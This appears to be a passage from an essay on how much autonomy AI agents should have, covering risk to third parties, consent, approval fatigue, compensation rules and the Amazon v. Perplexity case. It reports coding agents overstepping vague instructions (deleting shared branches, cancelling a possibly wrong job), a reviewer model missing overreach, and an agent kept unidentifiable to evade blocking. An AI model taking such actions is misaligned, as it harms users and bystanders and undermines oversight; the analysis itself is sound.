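The fourth ground is that a deployer decides about many cases at once and should choose what works best overall. In Thoma's account of this idea, an artificial agent that cannot bear moral responsibility acts as a "moral proxy", making decisions on a human's behalf, and it is often unclear whose. It might act for a "low-level agent", the individual who would otherwise have faced the choice, such as the owner of a car. Or it might act for a "high-level agent", such as a designer, distributor or regulator, who can fix how many machines behave. A deployer that sets one rule for all its customers is a high-level agent.

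Thoma argues that risk makes the two viewpoints lead to different designs, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities and on the value of every outcome. If every outcome were certain, one might hope that both would lead to the same design.

Suppose an AI travel agent can buy a non-refundable fare without approval. Half the time the fare leaves the traveller 200 euros better off, and half the time it leaves them 100 euros worse off. The average gain is 50 euros, but a traveller with little money to spare may reasonably decline the gamble, and so may want the agent to ask first.

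The expected gain from 1,000 independent bets of this kind is 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 euros. Each result lies 150 euros above or below its average, so the standard deviation of one bet, the usual measure of spread, is 150 euros. For independent bets, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of their number, so here it is 150 × √1,000, or about 4,700 euros. To produce a loss, the total would have to fall more than ten standard deviations below its average, which is practically impossible. Someone deciding for the whole series would seem foolishly timid to refuse it.

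In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can either save one person for certain at one accident or take a 50% chance of saving three at another. Many people would save the one, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But if a designer must fix the same choice for 100 independent emergencies, the safe policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The designer should therefore be risk neutral, which means judging policies by their average result and ignoring the spread. Engineers usually build agents this way already, by training them to maximise the expected value of some measure of success. Thoma thinks this practice tacitly favours the high-level view.

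In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson was troubled by a similar pattern, in which people refuse a single bet but accept a long series of them. Standard decision theory has difficulty making those preferences consistent. Thoma replies that the individual and the designer can disagree without either being inconsistent, because the individual faces only a single bet while the designer faces the whole series. For the same reason, the individual gains nothing by deferring to the designer. In the dispute over ethics settings for cars, a common rule could protect each owner from the others' selfishness. But a cautious traveller's odds stay the same whatever the other 999 do, so a common rule would only make her take a gamble she dislikes.

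Thoma concludes that this is a problem for the popular view that users and designers share responsibility. Anyone who will be held responsible for a choice has some claim to have it framed from her own perspective, but the agent can follow only one framing. If cars follow their owners' preference for caution and more people die overall, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the total number of deaths. If cars instead follow the designers' preference for the best average outcome, an owner's car may take a risk and save nobody when a safer choice was certain to save someone, and it seems unfair to blame the owner for that. Negotiation doesn't avoid the problem, because the parties would first have to agree on which decision they were negotiating about.

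The low-level answer almost certainly leads to worse results in total. The high-level answer gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and leaves users feeling responsible for actions they would not have chosen. Thoma does not settle the matter in general, but suggests in a shorter article for the London School of Economics that the right answer may vary with the context.

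### From the aggregate to the individual

The deployer's version of this argument depends on the cases being independent, as Thoma's examples explicitly are, but copies of one model may fail together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. N agents whose errors have correlation ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. By this formula, a group of 10 copies is worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and so is a group of 1,000.

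If each pair of the 1,000 bets has correlation ρ, the expected gain stays at 50,000 euros, but the standard deviation becomes 150 × √(1,000 × (1 + 999ρ)) euros.

| Correlation between any two bets | Standard deviation of the total, in euros |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,700 |
| 0.1 | 47,600 |
| 0.7 | 125,500 |
| 1 | 150,000 |

With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the expected gain, so the deployer could realistically lose money overall. At a correlation of 1, the deployer is in effect making a single bet with an even chance of losing 100,000 euros.

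The figure of 0.70 is probably much too high for rebooking, because Begin and colleagues gave every copy the same questions, whereas each traveller's trip is different. Correlation could still jump if an airline changed the format of its schedules and every copy misread the new one. Shavit and colleagues describe a lender whose chatbots normally fail in 1% of cases, which a few employees handle. If all the chatbots fail at once, those employees cannot cope and lending stops. Because such failures are rare, managers get little warning of them from routine operation and find it hard to justify paying for spare staff.

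Mixing models from different suppliers helps only partly. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 between models from different families, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Better models may not help, since agreement between models increases with their capability, according to research discussed in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026).

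Users are even less able than the deployer to foresee correlated failure, so the risk of it does not justify giving them the decision. It does give the deployer a reason for caution that individual users lack. The deployer could, for example, limit how many tickets its agents may buy in an hour without staff review. Asking travellers such as Ana to check their own dates may also help, because their mistakes are unlikely to all happen at once.

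Even if the bets were independent, the second difficulty would remain, which is that a total doesn't show who wins and who loses. If one person takes all 1,000 bets, her gains cover her losses. If 1,000 travellers take one each, about 500 of them lose 100 euros, although it is practically impossible for the group as a whole to lose. A company could collect all the winnings, cover all the losses and pay everyone about 50 euros, and then even a cautious traveller would have reason to accept. Without such an arrangement, the company is using the group's security to justify a gamble by each individual.

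Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition for imposing a risk on someone. The risk must be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The risk to frequent travellers who also benefit from cheap, quick rebooking might meet this condition. But Ben bears the largest share of the risk and gets none of the savings unless someone makes the company pay him.

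### The company's conflict of interest

Attitudes to risk explain little of the dispute between Ana, Ben and the company. Thoma's contrast is sharpest for choices that are rare and serious for the individual, but Ana stands to lose only 40 euros. The three disagree even when they all judge by average outcomes, which is the basis of the figures for the rebooking agent.

Changing from B to C would raise the expected number of errors over 1,000 trips from 20 to 50. The company would save 700 euros, but its users would lose 200 and their companions 3,000. The total cost to everyone is 5,000 euros under B and 7,500 under C, so a deployer that really chose by total cost would choose B. The company prefers C because its own accounts don't include Ben's losses.

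This weakens the argument from knowledge too. The company has the best data on error rates, but it also profits from the setting with the most errors and decides what to measure and publish. Concern for its reputation may restrain it, since travellers avoid an agent known for wrong bookings, but only if they learn of the errors and blame the company. Under Lange's account, a company with fiduciary duties would have to remove such a conflict, neutralise its influence or stop the activity, even if no user had yet come to harm. But it would owe those duties to Ana, as its user, and not to Ben, who has no relationship with the company from which they could arise.

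### Employers

The deployer's claim is strongest when the users are its own staff, because the employer pays for the agent and owns the work. Lange uses employment as his example of a relationship in which one side has discretion over the other's important interests without being a fiduciary. Vicarious liability also gives the employer a reason to want control. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. An employer in that position can reasonably forbid its staff to let an agent run unsupervised.

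An employer's choice of a high level of autonomy is harder to justify when an employee is left to answer for it. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount that Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that investigators thought would probably have prevented the crash, and that the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, believed the system was on. She said she had been watching a work messaging channel on company instructions, while Uber said she was supposed to do so only when she wasn't driving. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, and the head of their agency also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, originally with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

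Uber decided how much the car did alone, what the driver had to watch and how many people sat in the car. A second employee could have watched the messages, but would have cost more. An office can have the same arrangement, with less serious consequences. If a company's agent prepares payments and a clerk must approve 200 of them an hour, the company gets nearly all the speed of an agent that never asks for approval, and a named person to blame for the mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies the same imbalance in current law, which exposes the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

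An employee in this position also has a claim, though a narrower one than Ana's. She can insist on either having enough time and information to check whatever she must approve or not having to answer for it, but she cannot insist that the agent ask her less often, because the money and the work belong to her employer. The claim is stronger for a professional. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor using a diagnostic agent deployed by a hospital may bear more of the responsibility than a patient using a consumer app. A doctor who must answer for a diagnosis should be able to make the agent stop and show her its findings before it acts on them, even if the hospital would rather save the time.

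## Consent and its limits

The travel company could avoid much of this dispute by getting Ana to accept terms that let the agent buy tickets without asking her. It could then rely on her permission instead of its ownership of the software or its knowledge of error rates. But her permission justifies little if she didn't know what it covered, and it doesn't cover Ben unless he has let her decide for him.

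When a competent adult consents, she permits something that would otherwise violate her rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person agreeing to another person's doing something to her, under a certain description. Her consent is valid only if she has adequate information, is competent to decide and agrees voluntarily. It covers only what was described, so a patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to a biopsy. In medical research, participants may also withdraw at any point.

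Ana's consent waives only her own claims. If she lets the agent spend her money and a mistake costs her 40 euros, she may have no complaint. But if Ben loses 100 euros, she cannot waive his complaint unless he has authorised her to, as a patient might authorise a relative to make decisions for him.

### Accepting the terms

Most people barely look at the screen where they consent to a company's terms. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) recalls building a system that recorded which version of a technology company's terms each customer had accepted. The median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds, enough to read perhaps 15 words. The records proved that customers had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood them. An American statute can bind people to contracts their software makes without their knowledge, so a customer's acceptance may be legally binding even if it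 is poor evidence of consent.

Philosophers disagree about how much understanding consent requires. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything the other party ought to disclose. This seems right for someone who was offered a clear explanation and ignored it. But she must at least understand what she is authorising, as *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* maintains. Ana can skip the clause on service fees and still consent to use the agent. But she hasn't consented to the agent buying a non-refundable ticket without asking if she doesn't realise it may do so.

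One medical standard requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. A reasonable traveller would want to know that the agent errs 5% of the time under C and 2% under B, and that she may be unable to undo a mistake. The company could say this in two sentences. A longer document might protect the company better in court but leave Ana less informed.

Someone who already books her own flights rarely lacks the competence to consent. That competence doesn't require expertise, since patients consent to operations they could not perform.

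Whether Ana's agreement is voluntary depends on what happens if she refuses. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she consents. If the company offers automatic rebooking as an extra, available only under C, it gives her a new option that she can decline. But suppose an airline has cancelled her flight and the company already owes her a replacement. If the company withholds the replacement unless she accepts C, it is much more doubtful that her agreement is voluntary.

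Withdrawing consent is harder with an agent than with a doctor. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts who thought that existing consent mechanisms suit agents badly. These mechanisms treat consent as a single event, whereas an agent may try one service, fail and try another. An agent booking a restaurant might give the user's address to one provider before trying another that she would have preferred. If she withdraws her consent halfway, the first provider still has her address, and other agents further down the chain may carry on regardless. Similarly, Ana's right to stop the rebooking agent is of little use once it has bought the ticket.

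### Open-ended delegation

Suppose Ana types "sort out our trip" to an AI agent and goes to bed. She has given it some permission, but it isn't obvious whether that covers moving the holiday by two days, spending 600 euros or sending her passport details to a new airline.

Agents have caused trouble by acting on vague instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent started deleting copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on his own machine. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent chose the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

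Anthropic's automatic reviewer also has trouble with this condition. In an early evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as authorisation.

Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving their doctors permission to do whatever seems best. But they can't require consent to be completely specific, because every description leaves something out. One can also object that consent is a right and not a duty, so a patient who would rather not decide should be free to say so. This objection is most persuasive when she can change her mind, as when she tells her doctor to decide until she asks to be consulted again.

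Ana should be able to delegate many choices on the same terms. Her broad instruction covers what she would expect the task to involve, such as the choice of airline, and risks to her own money that she knew about and accepted. It isn't consent to a serious step that she neither foresaw nor had reason to expect. The company needs more specific permission before the agent takes such a step.

### Approval fatigue

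Setting A may not solve the problem, even though each approval concerns a particular flight at a particular price, because people who must approve many things stop paying attention to them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts when the company first described auto mode, and 97% by August 2026.

Those rates alone prove little, since most prompts concern harmless commands and an attentive user might approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the company's August announcement, testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The resulting approval rate of about 95% is close to the rate at which ordinary users approve all commands. An approval at that stage is therefore very weak evidence that the user finds the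 action acceptable. The testers had no projects of their own to protect, so real users may be more careful.

Many users also turn step-by-step approval into open-ended delegation themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to approving any command.

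Some philosophers would say that a user who approves a prompt without reading it has still consented, because the company did its part by giving her a fair opportunity to read it. But a company that knows people stop reading after 50 prompts has not done its part by showing them another. A doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a major risk should at least try to explain it again, and the company could similarly redesign its prompts.

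Jenkins and colleagues liken constant consent requests to cookie banners, which people have learned to dismiss. They describe an alternative in which the agent asks only when it departs from what its user expects, though where to set that threshold remains an open question. For especially sensitive decisions, the agent could require the user to prove her identity instead of clicking "yes". Ana might well give better consent by answering one clear question about the day and the fare under B than by approving 20 steps under A.

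### The argument for a third-party veto

However good Ana's consent is, Ben has not given his. Someone speaking for him could argue as follows.

1. Exposing people to serious risk without their consent wrongs them.
2. A freer agent exposes third parties to more risk.
3. Those third parties have not consented.
4. So the agent must run at its lowest autonomy setting.

If Ana isn't allowed to take 100 euros from Ben, it seems odd that she is allowed to expose him to a chance of losing 100 euros without asking. The company can't defend the arrangement as good value overall, because Ben never agreed to pay for other people's savings.

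However, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Ben faces a 1% chance of a costly error even under A. If any such risk wrongs him without his consent, his veto rules out A too, and the agent may not rebook the trip at all. Allowing A but forbidding B requires a reason to treat a 1% risk as acceptable and a 2% risk as "serious".

### The paralysis problem

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how probable a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates someone's rights. If any probability is enough, ordinary life becomes impossible, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the standard example. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die, so every resident could forbid everyone else to drive.

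Nozick thought that counting only risks above some threshold as rights violations fitted badly with the traditional view of rights, on which stealing even a penny or a pin violates them. That view sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, so it gives no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability for risks. Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher who also doubted that people have a general right against risk, objected that any threshold would be vague and that rights against risks above it would multiply.

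In the rebooking example, a threshold of 3% permits A and B but forbids C, while a threshold of 1.5% permits only A. The idea that Ben has rights gives no reason to prefer either figure. The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to each step or to the whole task. If the agent completed the task in five independent steps, each with a 1% chance of harming Ben, every step would pass the 1.5% test, but the chance of at least one harmful error would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, nearly as high as under C.

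Another reply is that people have rights against risk, but others may infringe them if they pay compensation. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems with both replies and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can justify a threshold.

One can still keep a weaker version of the first premise. Perhaps others don't always need Ben's permission to expose him to risk, but he has a claim against being exposed that they must answer. The theories that follow differ about what counts as an adequate answer.

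Dora is a useful test case for them because she has less connection to the agent. She has never met Ana, books her flights by telephone and gets nothing from the agent. The agent might confuse her booking with Ben's and cancel it, costing her 100 euros, much as the coding agent might have cancelled a stranger's job. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 per rebooking under B and 1 in 2,000 under C. Her expected cost per rebooking is then 1 cent under B and 5 cents under C.

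### A fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson arrives at the condition for imposing risks discussed earlier for deployers by correcting simpler rules. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he begins with the rule that a risk is acceptable if a benefit outweighs it. This rule lets one person bear a risk entirely for another's benefit. He then considers requiring that the benefit to the person exposed outweigh the risk, but that would forbid most driving, since a resident gains nothing from a particular stranger's journey.

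Reciprocity solves part of the problem. If others may expose me to the risks of their driving, I may expose them to the risks of mine. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, people who live near one factory may use products from a second, whose neighbours use products from the first. So Hansson asks whether the whole social system of risk-taking works to the exposed person's advantage. He also requires the system to be equitable, because otherwise his test could permit a society in which one class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

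Ben can accept some risk on these terms, because he needs someone to rebook his trip and may one day arrange a trip for Ana. But C is hard to justify to him because, as the earlier case of two travellers taking turns showed, both do worse if both choose C than if both choose B.

Dora's case is less clear. She doesn't benefit from any agent, but she does benefit from a system in which airlines and travel companies handle many people's bookings, with some risk of confusion. She may also impose small risks on others when she drives to the airport. Hansson's condition could therefore permit B. But almost any risk belongs to some system that is better for Dora than living without society, so whether the condition permits a risk depends mostly on its requirement of equity. The condition won't settle close cases until someone specifies what a fair share of the advantages would be.

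### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, gives a more definite test. An act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that each person's objection counts separately. Killing Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort is wrong because his objection is far stronger than any one of theirs, and theirs cannot be added together.

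Scanlon originally compared the burdens people would bear once the foreseeable outcomes had occurred. Johann Frick and others instead compare people's prospects in advance, weighting each possible harm by its probability. In Endörfer's example, Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but has a one-in-a-million chance of being injured by aeroplane debris. On Frick's approach, Jeb cannot reasonably reject air travel, because his risk is tiny and a ban would place a large burden on each traveller.

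If we treat euros as a rough measure of burdens, the test rules out settings A and C and leaves B. Moving from B to C would cost Ben 3 euros and save the company 70 cents, so Ben can reasonably reject C. Moving from B to A would save Ben 1 euro but cost Ana 4.60 euros, so she can reasonably reject A. The test therefore protects Ben from C without giving him a veto that would force everyone down to A.

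This result happens to match the setting with the lowest total cost. James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) raises the worry that judging prospects in advance might turn contractualism into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The two can still differ. If a change saved 1,000 users 1 cent each and cost Ben 3 euros, it would pass a cost-benefit test with a net gain of 7 euros. Under contractualism, Ben could reject it because no single user gains more than a cent.

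Dora gets much less protection. C costs her only 4 cents more than B, while it saves the company 70 cents, so her objection alone cannot rule out C. But over 10,000 rebookings under C, about five people in her position would lose their flights. Judged by outcomes, each of them can object to a loss of 100 euros, which is far more than the practice saves anyone else per trip.

Endörfer prefers to judge by outcomes, provided the harm is foreseeable. He treats harm as foreseeable when each of n people faces a chance of about 1 in n, and also describes this as a near certainty that somebody will suffer it. B meets the first version of this test but not the second, because if 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a flight, the chance that anyone loses one is only about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Under C that chance is over 99%, so C meets both versions.

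Judging by outcomes seems to bring back paralysis, since air travel will foreseeably injure someone like Jeb. Endörfer replies that compensation can remove the strongest objection. In his example, Jeb loses an arm and $500,000 would make up for it. Frick's approach gives no reason to prefer paying Jeb that sum afterwards to paying everyone at risk 50 cents beforehand, because the two have the same expected value. Endörfer finds it callous to tell an injured man that he has already had his 50 cents. Sending Dora 5 cents and then leaving her at the airport would be similarly callous.

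Compensation cannot justify everything. In Endörfer's example, a person fires a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, intending to pay if the gun goes off. This is wrong however much they pay. Endörfer also accepts that when the foreseeable harm is death, which nobody can compensate, his view may forbid practices that most people allow. Many contractualists prefer Frick's view because this makes Endörfer's demanding.

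### Tacit and hypothetical consent

Another way to answer the veto argument is to deny that third parties have withheld consent. But silence expresses consent only where people understand it that way, as when a patient sees a needle and holds out her arm. Ben doesn't tacitly consent to the agent by going on a trip that Ana arranges, because he doesn't know the agent exists. His silence would mean more if the company messaged him that it would move his flight to Tuesday unless he objected by noon, provided he received the message in time and could easily reply. The company couldn't message Dora, because it doesn't know in advance whose booking the agent will confuse with Ben's.

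One might appeal instead to what Ben would have agreed to if asked. Doctors rely on similar reasoning when they treat an unconscious patient whose wishes they can't discover. Ben would presumably agree to be rebooked, since the alternative is missing the trip, but he has no reason to prefer C to B. In his case, asking what he would consent to means asking what he has good reason to accept, which is the question contractualists already ask. Hypothetical consent is also a poor substitute for his answer when Ana could call him.

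Contract theorists sometimes imagine people choosing rules without knowing which position they will occupy. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average prospects, and John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. When the options are judged by expected cost, both rules select B for Ana, Ben and the company. But Hansson points out that any agreement reached this way comes from giving everyone the same rule for choosing under uncertainty, so people who actually differ about risk might not agree.

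### When waiting causes the harm

The veto argument also wrongly assumes that a freer agent always exposes third parties to more risk, when stopping to ask is sometimes more dangerous. Ambulances may ignore ordinary traffic rules because patients can't wait, even though this endangers other people on the road. James's explanation is that everybody has a good chance of needing an ambulance. Endörfer adds that the exemption would be hard to defend if speeding ambulances killed more people than they saved, and that it shouldn't cover delivering medicine for a cold.

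Rebooking can also be urgent. Suppose a storm cancels most flights while Ana is asleep. If the agent waits for her under B, there is a 10% chance that the last suitable seats will sell out, which would cost Ben 100 euros. His expected cost under B rises from 2 to 11.80 euros, while under C it stays at 5. A veto that held the agent to A would harm Ben, whom it was meant to protect. He is better off under C than under B whenever the chance of losing the seats by waiting exceeds about 3%.

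An agent can ask people fewer questions without its actions being checked less. Between May and June 2026, Anthropic examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. The gap is still evidence against assuming that a person's approval makes an agent safer for everyone else.

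### Which risks need consent

The veto argument holds only in a narrower form, for particular actions. The agent needs consent from Ben, or from someone he has authorised, before it uses or changes anything that is his. Changing his seat, spending his money or giving his medical details to an airline without that consent would interfere with his rights even if nothing went wrong. Deliberately putting him in grave danger also requires consent, and the company could not excuse doing so without it by offering to pay afterwards. In an emergency, when nobody can reach him or his representative, the company may do what he would most probably want.

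The standard for consent should be higher when the stakes are high or the person asking has a conflict of interest. Bioethicists apply this idea to doctors, and it also fits a company that saves money by not asking. If rebooking Ben's flight would change the day he travels, the company should get a clear answer from him or from someone entitled to give one.

Consent is not necessary for the remaining chance that an authorised rebooking goes wrong, or for remote risks to strangers such as Dora. Governments change traffic rules without asking each citizen, even though this changes everyone's chance of an accident. But the company must be able to justify the risk in a way that the person exposed could accept. It should take cheap precautions, such as having the agent match a booking code as well as a name, since Dora can reasonably reject a risk that the company could easily remove. It should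 also share the benefits fairly or compensate for losses, though Dora may struggle to find out whom to complain to. B can meet these conditions. C can meet them on the night of the storm, but not in ordinary cases, because Ben would then bear 3 euros of extra risk to save the company 70 cents.

Some users already make a similar distinction. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all the code he writes. When the agent reviews other teams' work on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review himself.

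## What affected third parties are owed

A clear answer from Ben about which day he flies protects him before the agent acts, but it doesn't help him if the agent then books the wrong day anyway. Nobody would even know to ask Dora. People outside the transaction may therefore want other protections. One is notice, which means being told that an agent is about to change something of theirs or has just done so. Another is a say, which is a chance to object or supply information that the company must consider but may override. A veto goes further, because the agent can't act without their agreement. A remedy comes afterwards, when somebody corrects the mistake or pays for it.

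The company could offer any of these without the others. It might tell Ben about a new flight but give him no way to change it, or pay him 100 euros for missing a trip he would rather have taken. But in practice the other three depend on notice, because Ben cannot object to a change or claim for a loss if he doesn't know what caused it.

Giving Ben a say can be valuable even if he has no veto, because he knows which days he is free. An error costs Ana, Ben and the company a total of 150 euros. If one message asking Ben for his dates cut the error rate under B from 2% to 1%, it would save the three of them a total of 1.50 euros on average. The company should send the message if sending and answering it would cost less than 1.50 euros.

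### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

Legal theory already distinguishes a veto from a remedy. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, separates who holds an entitlement from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts, which amounts to a veto. Under a liability rule, others may infringe the entitlement without asking if they pay a price set by a court or other outsider. An inalienable entitlement cannot be transferred, even if its holder wants to sell it.

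Suppose a property rule protects Ben, so he may insist on A. Moving to B would cost him 1 euro and save Ana and the company a combined 6.50 euros, so paying him any amount between 1 and 6.50 euros would leave all three better off. But he could hold out for 6 euros, and all three would have to spend time negotiating. If that time cost them more than 5.50 euros in total, the whole gain from the move, they would stay at A. Bargaining would be even harder with several companions who each held a veto.

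Under a liability rule, the company chooses the setting without bargaining and pays Ben if something goes wrong. The drawback is that somebody else decides what his loss is worth. A schedule of payments might allow 100 euros for a missed trip, which would be too little if the trip was to his sister's wedding.

Calabresi and Melamed also considered who holds the entitlement, using the example of a polluter and a neighbour. Under one rule, the polluter may pollute unless the neighbour pays him to stop. Ben is in that neighbour's position if the company owes him nothing. He could offer the company a euro to use B instead of C, which would save him 3 euros and cost the company 70 cents, but he would first have to know about the agent. Under another rule, the neighbour may stop the pollution if she compensates the polluter. Ben would then pay 70 cents for B and stop there, because getting A as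 well would cost him 6.50 euros for a benefit of 1 euro. Both rules lead to the setting with the lowest total cost, but they make the person at risk pay for his own protection.

Inalienability suits protections for people who are absent when others bargain. A rule that somebody must always be able to stop a running agent protects Dora, among others. If Ana and the company could waive it, they would give up her protection as well as their own.

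### Making the company pay for Ben's losses

In the example, a liability rule is enough to change the company's choice, even though Ben has no veto. If the company must pay Ben's losses, it adds his expected cost under each setting to its own and switches from C to B.

| Expected cost in euros | A: asks before every step | B: asks before irreversible steps | C: never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, paying nobody else's losses | 3.1 | 1.2 | **0.5** |
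| Company, paying Ben's losses | 3.1 + 1 = 4.1 | 1.2 + 2 = **3.2** | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 |
| Company, paying the losses of two fellow travellers | 3.1 + 2 = **5.1** | 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 |
| Everyone, with two fellow travellers | **11.5** | **7.0** | **12.5** |

With two companions, each of whom would lose 100 euros, the company moves to A to save 10 cents. That is a bad result, because the total cost to everyone is 11.5 euros under A and 7 under B. A would have the lowest total cost only with seven or more companions. The company now counts its own costs and the companions' losses but still ignores Ana's interruptions, which cost her 6 euros under A. Ana could probably pay the company to choose B, since she already deals with it. She would be 4.60 euros better off under B, and the company needs only 10 cents to agree. Ben could not have made a similar bargain so easily.

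A fault-based rule would also avoid the excess caution. Suppose the company owes compensation only if it chose an unreasonably risky setting, and courts consider B reasonable and C unreasonable. Its expected cost is 3.1 euros under A, 1.2 under B and at least 5.5 under C, so it chooses B however many companions there are. However, courts would need to know the error rates, which the company is best placed to measure. Ben would also bear his 2 euros of expected loss himself, because nobody is at fault for the errors that remain under B.

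These calculations assume that Ben always claims and gets paid. If he recovers a share *p* of his losses, the company expects to pay 1.2 + 2*p* euros under B and 0.5 + 5*p* under C. It prefers B only if *p* is greater than 0.7 ÷ 3, or about 23%. If Ben recovered a fifth of his losses, the company would pay 1.6 euros under B and 1.5 under C, and would go back to never asking. A right to compensation that few people manage to use may therefore not change the setting.

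Full compensation has the opposite weakness, because Ben has less reason to answer the company's message about his dates if he knows it will pay whatever happens. The company could reasonably pay him less if he ignored a clear question, but it should have to show that he received the question.

### A shop's right to refuse an agent

Vetoes are more practical for counterparties than for bystanders. A shop knows what it is selling, can publish its conditions once for everybody, and can refuse by declining the sale. Amazon has tried in court to establish such a veto against a company whose agent Amazon's customers had chosen to use.

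The facts below come from *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome. Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant in the "user-agent string", a label that a browser sends to a website. That identification would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

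Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the Assistant from the shop until trial. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a law firm's note on her order, interpreted it as allowing a platform to revoke an agent's access even if the user has consented, which would give the shop the protection of a property rule. The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

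Perplexity argued before the appeals court that none of its computers had ever entered Amazon's, because data went from Amazon to the user's computer and only then to Perplexity. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. It also argued that any intention behind the Assistant's actions was the user's. Amazon answered that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates the shop by itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's.

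On 4 August 2026 three judges ruled for Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. They reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it is the user who enters Amazon's site, with the tool's help. They added that the Act is mainly a criminal law, so courts must read any ambiguity against liability. They also said that Amazon's reading might make its own customers criminals for helping Perplexity access the site.

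They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had said that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but this harm falls first on customers who chose to use the Assistant. Only one of the security risks in the statement from Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

The ruling is narrow, and the judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, or whether the answer would change if it controlled the Assistant more closely. They noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, expects website owners to turn to claims for breach of contract, interference with their computers and unfair competition. It cites the case of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn. An appeals court had found that collecting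 public data was not hacking, but a district court later held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the judges. No ruling on the complaint had been reported by early December.

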